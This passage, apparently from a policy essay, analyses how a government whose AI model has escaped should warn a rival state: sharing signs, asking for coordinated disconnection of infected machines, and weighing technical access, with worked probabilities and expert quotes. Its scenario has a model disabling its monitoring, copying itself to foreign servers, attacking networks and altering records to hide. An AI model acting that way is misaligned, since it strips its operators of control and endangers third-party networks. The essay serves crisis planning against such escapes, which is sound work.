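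The rival can check this message by searching its own networks for the listed signs. If they lead to machines that are running a copy of the model and attacking other computers, the message is probably true. An attacker would rarely hand over such a list, because it would expose the attack. If the rival expects accurate signs from an honest government 70 percent of the time and from an attacker 5 percent of the time, receiving accurate signs should lower its estimate of the chance of an attack from one in two to one in fifteen. The rival should remain a little suspicious, since an attacker might sacrifice part of an operation to hide the rest.

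This message could harm the owner. The rival's hackers could use the flaws it lists against other targets until someone repairs them. More seriously, the rival could use the signs to find the model itself. A machine running the model has to hold its weights in usable form, so the rival's engineers could copy them before switching the machine off. A state that told a rival where to find its stolen uranium would run a similar risk, because the rival could keep it.

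American officials would take that danger seriously. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of improperly taking the output of American models, a charge China called groundless. A model's full weights would be worth much more than its output.

However, the weights are already in the rival's country, and the rival may find them without help once the copies start attacking its networks. Sharing the signs may therefore only speed up a loss that is already likely. The owner would have a stronger reason to withhold the signs if the copies were well hidden and the model was far ahead of anything the rival had.

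The rival might also suspect that the signs were a trap. If the owner sent a program for finding the copies, the rival's security staff would reasonably refuse to run it, because it could contain spyware. A written description of the signs is safer, since the staff can use it to write their own search program. They may still worry that somebody is trying to keep them busy searching rented servers while the real attack happens elsewhere.

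### A request to act

The government could ask the rival to cut off the 12 known machines on its territory at an agreed time, when the other countries will cut off theirs. If some machines were cut off earlier, the remaining copies might detect this and move. The company could try asking the hosting firms directly, but a firm in the rival state would probably tell its own government anyway.

By asking for help, the owner can get copies removed that it has no lawful way to reach. As the earlier example showed, it doesn't have to pay for that help.

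How much the request reveals depends on how the owner found the machines. Addresses from the company's own records reveal little beyond where the copies are, but if the owner's spies saw the copies from inside the rival's networks, the list would expose the spies' access. The owner could leave those machines off the list and rely on the rival to find them from the signs, though some copies might then survive longer.

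The rival can inspect each machine before cutting it off. It will not worry much about cutting off a server that a stranger rented last night with a stolen credit card. It would be right to hesitate if asked to shut down a power station's control system or a military network, because an enemy could start an attack by persuading it to switch off its own defenses.

The rival is more likely to agree to disconnect the machines from the network than to wipe them, since it can reconnect them within minutes if it suspects a trick. But a disconnected machine still holds the model's weights, which the rival can study at leisure, so the state that owns the model would prefer to have the machines wiped.

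If a state shared its best AI model with a rival, it could not confirm afterwards that the rival had deleted every copy. The rival might send records or photographs, as Russia did for buildings that Americans could not enter. But a Russian director had little reason to lie about new locks, whereas the rival would have a strong reason to keep the model, and no photograph can show that it has not kept a copy.

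### Technical access

The owner could offer to send engineers to work on the infected machines, or let the rival's engineers examine the model and its records in the laboratory that built it. The rival's engineers could see how the model got out and test whether the proposed repair works. Their inspection would also be the best evidence that the emergency was real, because the rival's own people would be looking at it.

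Neither offer is likely to work during the emergency. A visit to the laboratory could reveal training methods and the company's other projects. Foreign engineers working inside the rival's networks would learn how it defends them and might leave hidden code behind. A security officer dealing with a wave of intrusions would also have trouble telling an outsider who asks for a password from another intruder.

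A telephone line between technicians would be a more modest form of access, letting them answer each other's questions without touching each other's machines. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that named contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. In his view, the two countries would not need to trust each other before setting up such a channel, only to acknowledge that both are vulnerable. That seems right for the warning itself, but some of what a government might want to add may require trust.

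Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American research institute, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. The two countries could practice with invented incidents, so that they have at least spoken to each other before a real emergency.

In this case the government should probably give the warning and the signs together, but if a usable list of signs takes time, it should give the warning first. It could follow with a request about the machines in the company's own records. Access can wait until the copies have stopped spreading.

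### If the system never left the building

Now suppose the engineers find that the model has disabled its monitoring and copied itself between servers, but only inside the company's data center. Its operators have lost control of it, yet no copy has reached the rival.

| Message | Copies on the rival's computers | System inside one data center |
|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | Send at once | Usually keep quiet, unless the response is visible abroad |
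| Signs for recognizing it | Send as soon as they are usable | The rival has nothing to look for |
| Request to act | Send for machines in the company's records | The rival has nothing to switch off |
| Technical access | Leave until the copies stop spreading | Refuse, but consider describing the fault later |

The owner can shut the AI down itself, so this case is like the earlier example of a failure confined to one laboratory, where disclosure hurt the owner and helped nobody.

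A state might still want to describe what went wrong, because the rival's models could have the same fault. If they do, the description would help the rival, and perhaps the owner too, since an AI that escaped from the rival's laboratory could reach the owner's networks. But the description can wait for the slower dialogue on risks, after the company has repaired the fault and removed the details that would help a competitor. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends beginning with narrow risks of this sort, which both sides can treat as technical problems.

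The response to the failure might also alarm the rival. If the government abruptly shut down several large data centers and disconnected its military networks as a precaution, foreign intelligence services would notice and might think it was preparing for war. A warning without details could then be worth giving even though the system had not spread.

Engineers may not know at first whether a copy has escaped. The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how sure they should be before the government sends a full warning. In that example, disclosure meant a loss of 9 for the owner whether or not copies had reached computers that the rival could switch off, but it brought a benefit of 10 to the owner and 12 to the rival only if they had.

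At those invented values, ignoring any harm a false alarm does to the rival, the owner gains by warning only if it thinks the chance of an escape is above 90 percent. The two countries together gain if the chance is above about 41 percent. Between those figures, a warning would benefit the two countries combined but leave the owner worse off, so a government considering only the present emergency would stay silent. A promise of similar warnings in return could persuade it to speak. A bare warning would also do the owner less harm than the 9 assumed here, so the owner could send it sooner and provide the signs later if its engineers found evidence of an escape. They might need hours to find any, especially if the model had altered the records they were searching.
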